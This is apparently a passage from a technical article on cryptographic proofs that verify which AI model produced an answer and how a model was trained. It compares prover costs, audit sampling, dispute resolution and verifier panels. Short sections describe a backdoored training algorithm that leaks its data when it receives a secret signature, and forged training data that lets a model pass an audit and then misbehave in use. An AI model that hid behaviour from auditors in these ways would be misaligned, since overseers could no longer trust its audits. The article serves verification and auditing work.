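Anthropic presents this as early research, but the attestation methods it uses are already widely supported. They also add little computation, because the model runs normally and nobody has to prove each multiplication. The same approach could answer the evaluator's question if the attested program also hashed the weights and signed each prompt and answer. The developer wouldn't have to convert a floating-point model to integers.

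The evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the building. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could certify an answer from any model. Anthropic acknowledges that its design has a gap because techniques for sharing encrypted memory with AI processors are not yet well established. For now, Anthropic relies on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. If these protections fail, the developer may lose its weights and the evaluator may accept a false report.

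An attestation is also transferable, because anyone who trusts the manufacturer will accept the chip's signature. To fix this, the developer could keep the attestation secret and use the OR construction to prove that it either has a valid attestation or knows the evaluator's key. The circuit for this proof would only check a few signatures and hashes, so its size would not depend on the model.

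## What the proofs cost

As of November 2026, the best-documented provers for language models took roughly 40 to 95 times as long as running the model. The developer has to spend this time on every proof. It also has to commit to the model once and needs a machine with a lot of memory. The evaluator has to download and check each proof. Making a proof convince only the evaluator adds further overhead, which nobody appears to have measured for a language model.

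### Why proving takes longer than running the model

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, has circuits built for multiplying small numbers. It discards most intermediate values as soon as the next step has used them, but a prover has to commit to them. When Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, it commits to about 83 billion intermediate values, or 20 million per token. It adds redundancy with an error-correcting code, which doubles the amount of data, and hashes the result. It also makes 108 billion lookups to prove rounding, softmax and similar steps. The model multiplies 8-bit numbers, but the prover works with 31-bit numbers and random challenges about 124 bits long.

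Matrix products take up most of the time when a model runs, but sumcheck makes them quick to prove. Solberg attributes almost all of the proving time to commitments, lookups and constraints. Attention takes especially long to prove because every score between two tokens needs its own committed value and lookup. Sable took 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens, and 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens, which together have the same number of tokens but a quarter as many scores.

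Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, because in each round of sumcheck the prover must hash its last message to get the next challenge. A single layer takes thousands of rounds. At first the GPU spent much of its time waiting for instructions. Recording the instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others cut the time for 4,096 tokens from 133 seconds to 106, and later changes brought it down to 92.5 seconds.

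Memory limits the length of text that a prover can handle. The intermediate values for 16,384 tokens would fill about 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values that it doesn't have room to store. It still needs 72 gibibytes of GPU memory and 175 of ordinary memory. A text twice as long doesn't fit on the same GPU.

The overhead depends on what the prover is compared with. Sable's 92.5 seconds is 50 times as long as Solberg's own integer engine takes for the same work, and about 90 times as long as a well-tuned engine takes using FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. In both comparisons, the engine mostly reads a finished text, so it can process many tokens at once. Writing is much slower because the model produces one token at a time and the GPU has to read all the weights again for each one. Solberg's engine writes 27.5 tokens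 a second for a single user, so a 4,000-token reply would take about 145 seconds, longer than Sable takes to prove it. With 32 users at once, the engine writes 428 tokens a second in total, about ten times as fast as Sable proves them.

### Earlier systems

Mystique (2021) was one of the early systems for proving neural network computations. It uses VOLE, the method of secret tags described earlier, and adds ways to convert between whole numbers and individual bits. Only an evaluator that holds the secret Δ can check a VOLE proof, so Mystique is a designated-verifier system. Most later systems for language models are publicly verifiable.

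In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove the computation of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on 2,048 tokens, after a one-time commitment that took 986 seconds. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) rounds the proving time to 15 minutes and compares it with less than 0.1 seconds per token to run the model. In 2025, Qu and colleagues proved GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. They report 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model.

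Some widely repeated estimates make these systems look much slower than they were. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a check that takes less computation, estimates that proving a 2,000-token reply with such a system takes about 23 days and validating it takes 18 days. Those figures are almost exactly 2,000 times zkLLM's 986-second commitment time and 803-second proving time, respectively. This suggests that the estimate counted both times again for every token and treated proving time as checking time. A developer needs to commit only once per model, and one proof can cover a whole text.

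*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) describes proving as thousands of times slower than running a model. That claim is based on zkLLM, and later systems are faster. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, needs about 1/54 of zkLLM's proving time for each token and each parameter the model uses, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU.

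Some recent provers are slower. According to Anthropic's report, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the model that FlashProve was tested on. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core, but notes that the preprint describes no experimental setup.

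Other systems are harder to compare because their published figures are incomplete. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve works with GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2, and that its proving time grows more slowly than model size. This can't be true of the total time for a dense model, because the prover must at least run the model, which uses all its weights for every token. *NANOZK* proves a model one layer at a time. A survey by dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, reports that checking one layer takes 24 milliseconds and that the proofs are about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, an earlier toolkit. A model with 64 such layers would need 64 checks, which would take about 1.5 seconds in total.

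The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, a data-centre GPU. According to noze, the company calls these alpha results, and its system handles up to 16,000 tokens and converts the matrix multiplications to integer arithmetic. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures.

### FlashProve

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype for provable inference. Anthropic released the prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One of the uses Anthropic proposes matches the running example.

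The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released with open weights. It is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. The model has about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. The team started from a version with 4-bit weights and converted it into an exact integer model. The proofs are hash-based and hide the weights, and anyone who has the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check them.

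| Cost | Who bears it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the model | Developer, once | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | Developer | About 110 tokens a second on one H100, or 9.3 seconds per 1,024-token request |
| Memory | Developer | One 80-gigabyte GPU and 260 to 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory |
| Storing and sending a proof | Both | 18.8 megabytes per request |
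| Checking a proof | Evaluator | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

The commitment can't be reused indefinitely because each proof opens a small part of the encoded weights, and the random masking can hide only a limited number of openings. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests. Spread over that many requests, the 39 minutes spent on the commitment come to a fraction of a millisecond each. A developer that updates its model every week would have to commit again every week, but the commitment would still take far less time than the proofs.

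The speed of 110 tokens a second applies to full batches of 24 requests. A batch takes 223 seconds, so an evaluator that challenges one reply may wait several minutes for the proof.

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used engine, running the same model in FP8 on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM across all the runs and about 94 times as long under the heaviest load. The comparison covers reading prompts but not generating responses. A provider that wanted to prove everything would need dozens of GPUs for each one it uses to read prompts. Proving one request in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to the computing it uses for reading prompts.

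FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than most real conversations contain. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights. A developer could avoid this by handing over proofs at fixed times.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

By default, a proof checks only the one token that the integer model rates most likely to follow the given text. The test is therefore weak if the substitute is similar to the committed model. A substitute that picks the same token nine times out of ten would pass nine checks out of ten.

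The developer can also prove every token of a stored reply. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that this made no measurable difference to speed, which makes sense because the proof has to cover the model's computation for the whole text anyway. But this proof uses the looser mode mentioned earlier, which allows some mismatches within limits the parties set.

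The looser mode exists because FlashProve proves an integer model, while most services run floating-point ones. Anthropic's team took 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point inference and compared each token with the integer model's top-ranked token. None of the replies matched at every position. The team scored these replies without making full proofs, so the result shows how often the integer and floating-point versions disagree and isn't evidence that the proof system failed.

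On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer model's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. As with Sable's integer model, even these small differences mean that few long replies match throughout.

The formal verification covers more of the system than it does in most of the projects described earlier. The team proved in Lean that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false claims except with small probability, and hides the weights. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that this verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, but the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the prover has no formal verification. An error in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the weights. Anthropic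 doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

### Comparing the figures

All the measurements below come from the systems' developers. Each speed is the number of tokens divided by the total proving time, excluding the one-time commitment.

| System and model | Hardware | Tokens in each text | Tokens per second | Proof size | Checking time | Who can check | Source of figures |
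|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2 13B | One A100 | 2,048 | 2.6 | | | Anyone | Its developers, via Solberg |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core processor | Not stated | 21.8 seconds per proof | | | Anyone | Qu and colleagues, via Solberg |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | Up to 16,000 | 53–77 | | | Not stated | The company |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 1,024 | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17 s, 24 threads | Anyone | Anthropic |
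| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 44 | 141 MB | 19 s, one core | Anyone | Solberg |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 41 | 362 MB | 40 s, one core | Anyone | Solberg |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 48 | 111 MB | 20 s, one core | Anyone | Solberg |

FlashProve and Sable are about equally fast after adjusting for the number of parameters that each token uses. Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by that number of parameters, which gives 0.56 trillionths of a second for FlashProve, between 0.48 and 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, and 30.2 for zkLLM. Before this adjustment, FlashProve looks more than twice as fast as Sable, but its model uses half as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B.

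FlashProve is clearly faster than Sable on mixture-of-experts models. Sable takes 3.4 to 6.3 trillionths of a second for Qwen3-30B-A3B, partly because it has to handle all 30.5 billion weights even though each token uses only 3.3 billion.

The correction doesn't account for differences in what the systems prove. FlashProve hides the weights, but Sable does not. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random draws and the point at which the reply ends. FlashProve's short texts also require little attention computation, whereas attention is about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens. zkAgent's 0.40 seconds per token is for GPT-2, a model more than 100 times smaller than any in the table except zkGPT's, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a large model.

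Proof sizes also depend on design choices. Sable's proofs are large because the checker opens each of tens of thousands of columns of data at many random positions. Solberg considers this size acceptable for an auditor but not for a service that attaches a proof to every reply.

### An audit of 10,000 requests

Suppose the evaluator asks for proofs of 10,000 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, and the developer uses FlashProve on one H100.

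- The requests contain 10.24 million tokens. At 110 tokens a second, the developer needs about 26 hours to prove them.
- At 18.8 megabytes each, the proofs take up 188 gigabytes.
- At 17 seconds each, checking them one after another takes the evaluator about 47 hours.

The evaluator can reduce the 47 hours on the same computer by checking 24 proofs at once, with one thread for each. A single check takes 17 seconds on 24 threads and 21 seconds on one, so the extra threads hardly help. If the computer has enough memory and the checks don't slow each other down, all 10,000 take about two and a half hours.

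Based on Anthropic's overhead figures, running the model on these requests would take 17 to 22 minutes on an H100. Checking a proof is therefore slower than running the model on the text, as it was for the small model that South and colleagues tested. However, the evaluator can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without the model's weights.

Longer requests take much more work to prove. Sable would take about 257 hours to prove 10,000 requests of 4,096 tokens one at a time, and the proofs would fill 1.4 terabytes. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents per request on a rented GPU, or $640 for the whole audit. Proving four requests together reduces the price to 4.4 cents per request.

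An evaluator that only wants to know whether the developer is substituting models needs far fewer than 10,000 proofs. As calculated earlier, 44 random challenges give a 99% chance of catching a developer that uses a substitute model for a tenth of its replies. The table extends that calculation to lower substitution rates, again assuming that every reply from a substitute model fails the check.

| Share of requests substituted | Challenges | Proving on one H100 | Size of the proofs | Checking one after another |
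|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 7 minutes | 0.8 GB | 12 minutes |
| 1% | 459 | 71 minutes | 8.6 GB | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 12 hours | 87 GB | 22 hours |

These numbers apply when each proof strictly checks the whole reply. By default, FlashProve checks one token, so a substitute model that agrees with the committed model 90% of the time fails one challenge in ten. If the developer substituted 10% of requests, 1% of challenges would expose the substitution, and the evaluator would need 459 challenges instead of 44.

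At these sampling rates, the proofs may not be the developer's largest expense, because the developer also has to serve the integer model to every user. In Solberg's test with 32 users, each sending a 4,096-token prompt and receiving 512 tokens, the integer engine produced 213 tokens a second in total and a standard FP8 engine produced 366. The developer would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs for all its traffic. Much of the gap arises because the integer engine processes prompts slowly, which better software could improve. For a single user, the integer engine generated tokens slightly faster than the FP8 engine.

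Making the integer model more faithful to the original would also slow down proving. Solberg estimates that storing attention's queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 would recover about a third of the lost accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B. This change would make proofs take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384.

### Checking only part of the computation

The evaluator can also sample within a single request. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, and the evaluator inspects a few of them. This needs far less computation than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee.

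In one approach, the developer hashes the values into a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal any entry later and show that the entry has not changed. The evaluator then follows random paths backwards from the answer:

1. It picks a value in the last layer and asks for the numbers that went into it.
2. It recomputes the value and compares.
3. It picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the process until it reaches the prompt.

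If the developer runs a cheaper model and tries to pass off its answer as the committed model's, at least one value in the trace will not follow from its inputs. If each path has a 5% chance of passing through such a value, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 90 paths will do so. The developer only has to hash the values in the trace and reveal a few of them, which can take milliseconds instead of minutes.

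The guarantee depends on how many inconsistencies a cheating developer has to leave. If two models compute very different intermediate values, the developer should have to leave many, but one that changed a single value close to the answer might leave only one. The method also reveals weights, because the evaluator needs 4,096 of them to recompute one value in a layer with 4,096 inputs. A developer with a secret model would therefore have to prove each step in zero knowledge.

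*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes such a combination. The provider can serve its normal floating-point model instead of an integer one. It commits to the values the model produces, then proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct to within the expected rounding error. Song, an independent researcher, tested the rounding limits on five models and reports no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic.

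If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k samples detect it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song's default for σ is one half. When the developer gets its samples from a Fiat–Shamir hash, it can keep changing its commitment until the samples miss every error. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With 105 samples, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2⁻⁴¹. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps, for a total of 315.

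Another advantage of a live session with a designated verifier is that the evaluator can choose the samples after the developer has committed, which removes these extra attempts. By Song's formula, twenty samples from a group are then enough to reduce the developer's chance of success to about one in a million.

The standard's weakness is that it allows errors below the threshold σ. With σ at one half, a provider could skip just under half the work on every reply and still meet the standard. Lowering σ to 0.1 raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then requires about 6.6 times the resources.

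The prototype doesn't yet deliver the savings either. With 153 samples, the prototype took 450 seconds on a workstation GPU to produce one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. FlashProve averages 9.3 seconds for a full proof of a much larger model. Song also lists the zero-knowledge argument for this version as unfinished.

The checks with the least overhead require the evaluator to have the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) condenses the intermediate values into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for 1,024 tokens. The evaluator reruns the model and compares fingerprints, so the method suits only open models.

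### The cost of convincing only one party

None of the table's full proofs of a large language model is known to be non-transferable, so the overhead of designating a verifier has to be estimated. FlashProve and Sable are specialised provers with no single circuit to which Li and Zhang's OR gate could be added, so the developer would have to wrap their proofs in a second proof, as described earlier.

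Solberg worked out how much computation it would take to shorten a Sable proof by wrapping it. Checking a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million runs of a hash function's core step and 11 million multiplications in the larger field from which the random challenges are drawn. Solberg built a circuit for the hashing and found that proving all of it would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time the original proof takes. Solberg estimates that including the multiplications would raise this to about 10%.

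If designation adds the estimated 10%, it would raise the proving time from 92.5 seconds to about 102. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate comes from a cost model that predicted only 38 seconds for the original proof. Nobody has yet built the circuits for the multiplications or the zero-knowledge version of the outer proof that the developer would need.

If someone builds that version, it would also solve Sable's problem with secret weights. The first proof leaks information about the weights, but the developer would keep it private and send only the second one. The evaluator could forge the second proof on a single GPU in roughly ten seconds, the same time it takes to make a real one.

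VOLE proofs like Mystique's need no wrapping because they are designated from the start, but they require sending far more data. Sable commits to about 20 million intermediate values per token. At four bytes per value, a VOLE prover would send about 83 gigabytes for a 1,024-token request, more than 4,000 times the size of a FlashProve proof. This estimate is rough, since a VOLE system would arrange the computation differently. An audit of 44 requests would require about 3.7 terabytes, and the evaluator would have to process all of it while the developer was proving.

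## What the chosen verifier can do with the result

The main objection to designated-verifier proofs is that they can't settle a dispute. Suppose the evaluator finds that the developer served a cheaper model and wants to show this to a court or the public. Or suppose the evaluator makes a false accusation and the developer wants to clear its name. The argument goes as follows:

1. To win the dispute, a party has to convince someone who took no part in the check.
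2. A non-transferable proof gives that person no reason to believe the claim, because the evaluator could have made the proof itself.
3. Neither party has any better evidence.
4. The proof therefore can't settle the dispute.

Premise 2 holds when the evaluator presents the proof, but it is weaker when the developer does. Anyone can check a proof made with Li and Zhang's OR gate, so if the evaluator says that the developer never sent a valid proof, the developer can show one to the court. Only someone who knew either the committed weights or the evaluator's key could have made it. The evaluator must then withdraw the accusation, admit to forging a proof in its opponent's favour, or say that its key leaked.

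A VOLE proof doesn't give the developer this defence. Checking the proof requires the evaluator's secret numbers, and an evaluator that didn't commit to those numbers beforehand can show the court different ones that make the proof fail.

Public verifiability wouldn't help an evaluator who complains that a proof failed or never arrived. Anyone can make up a string of bytes that fails the check and claim that the developer sent it, and the evaluator can't show that it received nothing.

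| What happened | Ordinary public proof | OR-gate proof | VOLE proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer failed or ignored a challenge | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| The developer proved a harmful answer and now denies it | Evidence against the developer | No evidence | No evidence |
| The evaluator falsely says that a valid proof failed | Evidence against the evaluator | Evidence against the evaluator, unless its key leaked | No evidence |

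For OR-gate proofs, designating a verifier makes a clear difference only when the developer denies a harmful answer that it has already proved its model produced. Non-transferability is meant to protect the developer in that situation, so the parties have to decide in advance whether a court should be able to override that protection.

### A second proof for the court

Premise 3 is easier to attack, because the developer can prove the same claim again to someone else. Jakobsson and colleagues recommended their single-message scheme for contracts partly because others can verify a signature if the signer agrees. The new proof doesn't have to be public, because the developer can designate the court as its verifier if the court registers a key. A leaked copy would then give the press no evidence that the claim is true.

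An honest developer can clear its name this way if it has kept the old weights and the random seed, but a dishonest one will refuse or say the weights are gone. The evaluator therefore needs a contract or law that obliges the developer to keep the weights and seed and to answer the court's challenge, so that a dishonest developer fails in front of the court instead of in private.

The court must also know that the service gave answer y to prompt x. Otherwise, the evaluator could invent an answer and demand a proof that the service can't produce. The service could sign every reply, but an ordinary signature would let the evaluator prove to anyone what the model wrote.

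An undeniable signature, which nobody can verify without the signer's help, suits this purpose better. The developer would sign each reply and give the evaluator a designated-verifier proof that the signature is genuine. In a dispute, the court could order the developer to confirm or disavow the signature, and then to prove that the reply came from the committed model.

### Commitments and signed verdicts

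A commitment published in advance stops the developer from choosing a more convenient model after the dispute begins. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applies this idea to training. The trainer publishes hashes of its data and weights, along with zk-SNARKs showing that it trained the model on that data. It can later prove the answer to an audit question about the same data and weights. Anyone can verify these proofs, but a developer could instead publish the commitment and designate a verifier for each answer.

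Opening the commitment would show which weights it stands for, but would also reveal them to whoever sees the opening. A court could limit that exposure by having its own expert receive the weights and rerun the model. Even then, the commitment wouldn't show which model the service had used for a particular reply, so the court would still need the signed reply.

The evaluator can also sign its verdict. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an auditor may sign the commitment to a model that has passed its audit. Customers can then demand proofs that their answers came from the committed model. Anyone who trusts the auditor can rely on the signature, and the underlying proof protects the auditor from being deceived by the developer.

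A signed verdict can also reveal less than a public proof would, since the auditor might disclose only that the model passed and none of the prompts or answers. But the verdict is weak evidence if the auditor is a party to the dispute, and a dishonest auditor can sign a false "fail". A developer that receives one would need to repeat the proof for a second auditor.

### A panel that can forge only together

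Sharing the verifier's role among several parties reduces how much outsiders must trust any one of them. With the combined key from the 1996 scheme described earlier, the members can forge a proof only if they all cooperate. Separate proofs for each member wouldn't give this protection, because each member could forge its own.

If a forgery requires every member of the panel to take part, an outsider who is sure that at least one would refuse can rule it out. If the outsider thinks that each of five members would take part with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so is 1 in 32. A large or varied panel therefore gives outsiders more reason to believe the proof, which makes it more useful in a dispute but less private for the developer.

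Adding a respected judge to the panel would convince everyone who trusts the judge. The developer chooses whose keys to combine, so it must agree to this before making the proof. The scheme doesn't help the panel show that a challenge failed, since the members can offer only their word that no valid proof arrived.

### A panel that tolerates dishonest members

In the threshold system by Baum and colleagues, the members of a panel hold shares of the developer's secret values, and the panel can certify failures as well as successes. The system's guarantees hold if at most t of the n members are dishonest, where t must be less than n/4 in the faster protocol and less than n/3 in the slower one.

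The bounds come from the need to correct false shares. The shares of one value are points on a polynomial of degree t. To recover a polynomial of degree k when up to t of the n points are false, the panel needs n > k + 2t. In the faster protocol, members multiply their shares, which gives points on a polynomial of degree 2t, so n must exceed 4t. In the slower protocol, the developer supplies extra values so that members can check products using only additions. This keeps the degree at t, so n only has to exceed 3t.

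The table shows the measured times for a circuit with a million AND gates.

| Members | Dishonest members tolerated | Protocol | Preparation | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Faster | 96 ms | 30 ms | 90 ms |
| 4 | 1 | Slower | 99 ms | 180 ms | 200 ms |
| 7 | 2 | Slower | 114 ms | 188 ms | 213 ms |
| 100 | 20 | Faster | 431 ms | 176 ms | 219 ms |
| 100 | 30 | Slower | 595 ms | 562 ms | 891 ms |

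The computers in these tests exchanged messages in under a millisecond, so a panel spread across several countries would take longer. The tests didn't include neural networks. A language model would require tens of gigabytes of messages per request, as it would with a VOLE proof.

If the developer is honest, the honest members either all accept the proof or all name the same cheating members. If the developer has no valid secret data, the honest members either agree that the proof failed or identify who cheated. Members sign the shares they send during preparation, so a dishonest member can't frame an honest one by inventing a bad share.

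If the members also sign their verdicts, an outsider who trusts that at most two of seven are dishonest needs only three matching signatures, because at least one must come from an honest member. If more than t members are dishonest, the guarantee no longer holds, and honest members may reach different verdicts or even accuse each other.

### A customer checking a paid service

A customer who suspects that a provider is serving a cheaper model usually wants a refund. Non-transferability doesn't weaken the customer's case much, because the case rests on a failed or missing proof, which would be hard to demonstrate under any system. To pursue the refund, the customer needs a signed reply and an arbitrator with authority over the provider. A second proof for the arbitrator would be practical, since it would take only a few seconds of computing for a short reply.

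Speed matters more if every customer expects a proof immediately. *OATH* (2024), a system for proving that a model treats groups fairly, separates the time a customer waits from work the provider can do later. It reports a customer wait of 0.23 seconds for all the models tested, compared with 236 seconds for an earlier system, FairProof, on a network with only 130 parameters.

Designation protects the customer's privacy. If someone steals a conversation about an illness together with its non-transferable proof, the proof doesn't help the thief show that the conversation is real.

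Designating the verifier can also protect the provider's revenue. Jakobsson and colleagues describe a software vendor that proves its programs are genuine and virus-free, but only to clients who pay for this service. Several clients could register one key together and pay once for a proof that convinces them all, so the vendor has to check who holds each key. An AI provider that charged for proofs would have the same problem.

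In this case, non-transferability helps with privacy and makes little difference to refunds, but it harms a customer who wants to publish a genuine answer that the provider denies.

### An auditor checking confidential training

Regulators may want to know how a company trained a model on data it can't disclose. Testing the finished model often isn't enough. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a training algorithm that behaves normally until its input contains a valid digital signature, and then outputs the training data. An auditor who can only submit datasets and inspect the resulting models can't produce the signature, so they won't find the backdoor.

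*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) lets a company prove that its training method itself was fair. It combines new methods for training decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, with zero-knowledge proofs that the company followed those methods. On four datasets, including criminal-justice and credit records, a company could certify a tree's fairness to an auditor in under two minutes.

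The result held for two definitions of fairness: demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and equalised odds, which requires equal error rates. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023) notes that this approach avoids the risk that an auditor will test a finished model on unrepresentative data.

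*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) did the same for differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Replacing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. With ε = 0.55, that factor is about 1.73.

The company trains in repeated steps. It picks a random batch of records, calculates how each one would change the model, shrinks the largest changes, adds random noise and updates the weights. The noise provides the privacy but reduces accuracy, so a dishonest company might try many random seeds and keep the most accurate model. The protocol prevents this by having both parties choose the seed:

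1. The company commits to a secret random string, say 1011.
2. The auditor sends its own random string, say 0110.
3. The company combines them bit by bit, writing 1 wherever they differ, which gives the seed 1101.

The company then proves that it used this seed but keeps the seed secret, because an auditor that knew it could learn about the training data. An auditor that chose the seed by itself could also bias the training and blame the company for the result.

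Only the auditor can check the proof, because it uses secret tags like those in VOLE proofs. The experiments ran on two Amazon servers and used two standard sets of small images.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Proved ε | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.18 | 4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 88% | 0.28 | 25 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 0.55 | 100 hours |
| MNIST | 98% | 0.74 | 100 hours |

These times are for a simple classifier, logistic regression, trained on features that another program had extracted from the images. Proving the training of a whole network takes far longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. zkLLMPoT instead proves properties of the finished language model, so the proof size and checking time don't depend on the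 number of steps. Its prototype's measurements cover the main transformer operations.

A valid proof can still lead the auditor to a misleading verdict. Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knows the audit in advance can design training data so that an honestly trained model passes and then behaves badly in use. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new data of the same kind. They list both of the audit systems above as vulnerable to forged training data. For audits that use test data, they propose that the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh data, and that the auditor never reuse that data. *AudiFair* combines commitments with joint coin tossing so that neither side can manipulate the test data.

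For training audits, non-transferability matters little if the public trusts the auditor, because people rely on the auditor's signed verdict. It also gives the company little protection, since a leaked proof that ε is 0.55 would rarely embarrass anyone. If people don't trust the auditor, non-transferability does harm, because the auditor can't use the proof to convince them. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* aims for a form of public verification for this reason, as does *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* for decision trees.

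### States verifying an agreement on AI training

States might agree to limit the computing power used to train a model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check such a limit without revealing the model or its architecture:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training procedure on a public ledger.
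2. During training, it also publishes hashes of selected intermediate values.
3. Devices that the auditor installs on the network hash the messages between the computers. This stops the developer from inventing records of a training run that never took place.
4. The auditor picks steps and values at random, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that they follow from the committed procedure.

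If at least 1% of the entries in a chosen table of values are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random samples include no wrong entries is about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01% are wrong, the same number of samples finds an error 37% of the time. Each proof also updates a running total of the computation used, which must stay below the agreed limit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these measures would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the computation exactly repeatable. They expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months, but list 13 unsolved problems. One is proving the backward pass of training (the calculation of how to adjust the weights) for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has done this, presumably meaning in the floating-point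 arithmetic that chips actually use, since they report in their survey that other systems have proved it for larger models in whole-number arithmetic. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

Non-transferability would do the most harm in this case, because a state that discovers a violation has to persuade other governments, and some of them will suspect it of lying. The proposed design largely avoids this problem because its hashes are public and its final proof requires no further exchange with the developer.

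If the states still wanted designated verifiers, they could form a panel, but allied members might cheat together. If five might do so, the slower threshold protocol would need at least 16 members and the faster one at least 21. Any six members could also pool their shares and recover the developer's secrets, a risk that a state with a valuable model is unlikely to accept.

The combined key from the 1996 scheme doesn't carry that risk, because the members never hold shares of the developer's secrets. Every state that contributed a key would have reason to believe the proof. Governments outside the agreement could doubt it only if they thought all the members, including rivals, had forged it together, so with a panel that broad, the proof would in practice be transferable.

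If the auditor posted a challenge on a public ledger with a deadline, the ledger could also show that the developer had ignored it. But states may be reluctant to issue such challenges. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a challenge inspection, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that none has ever done so.
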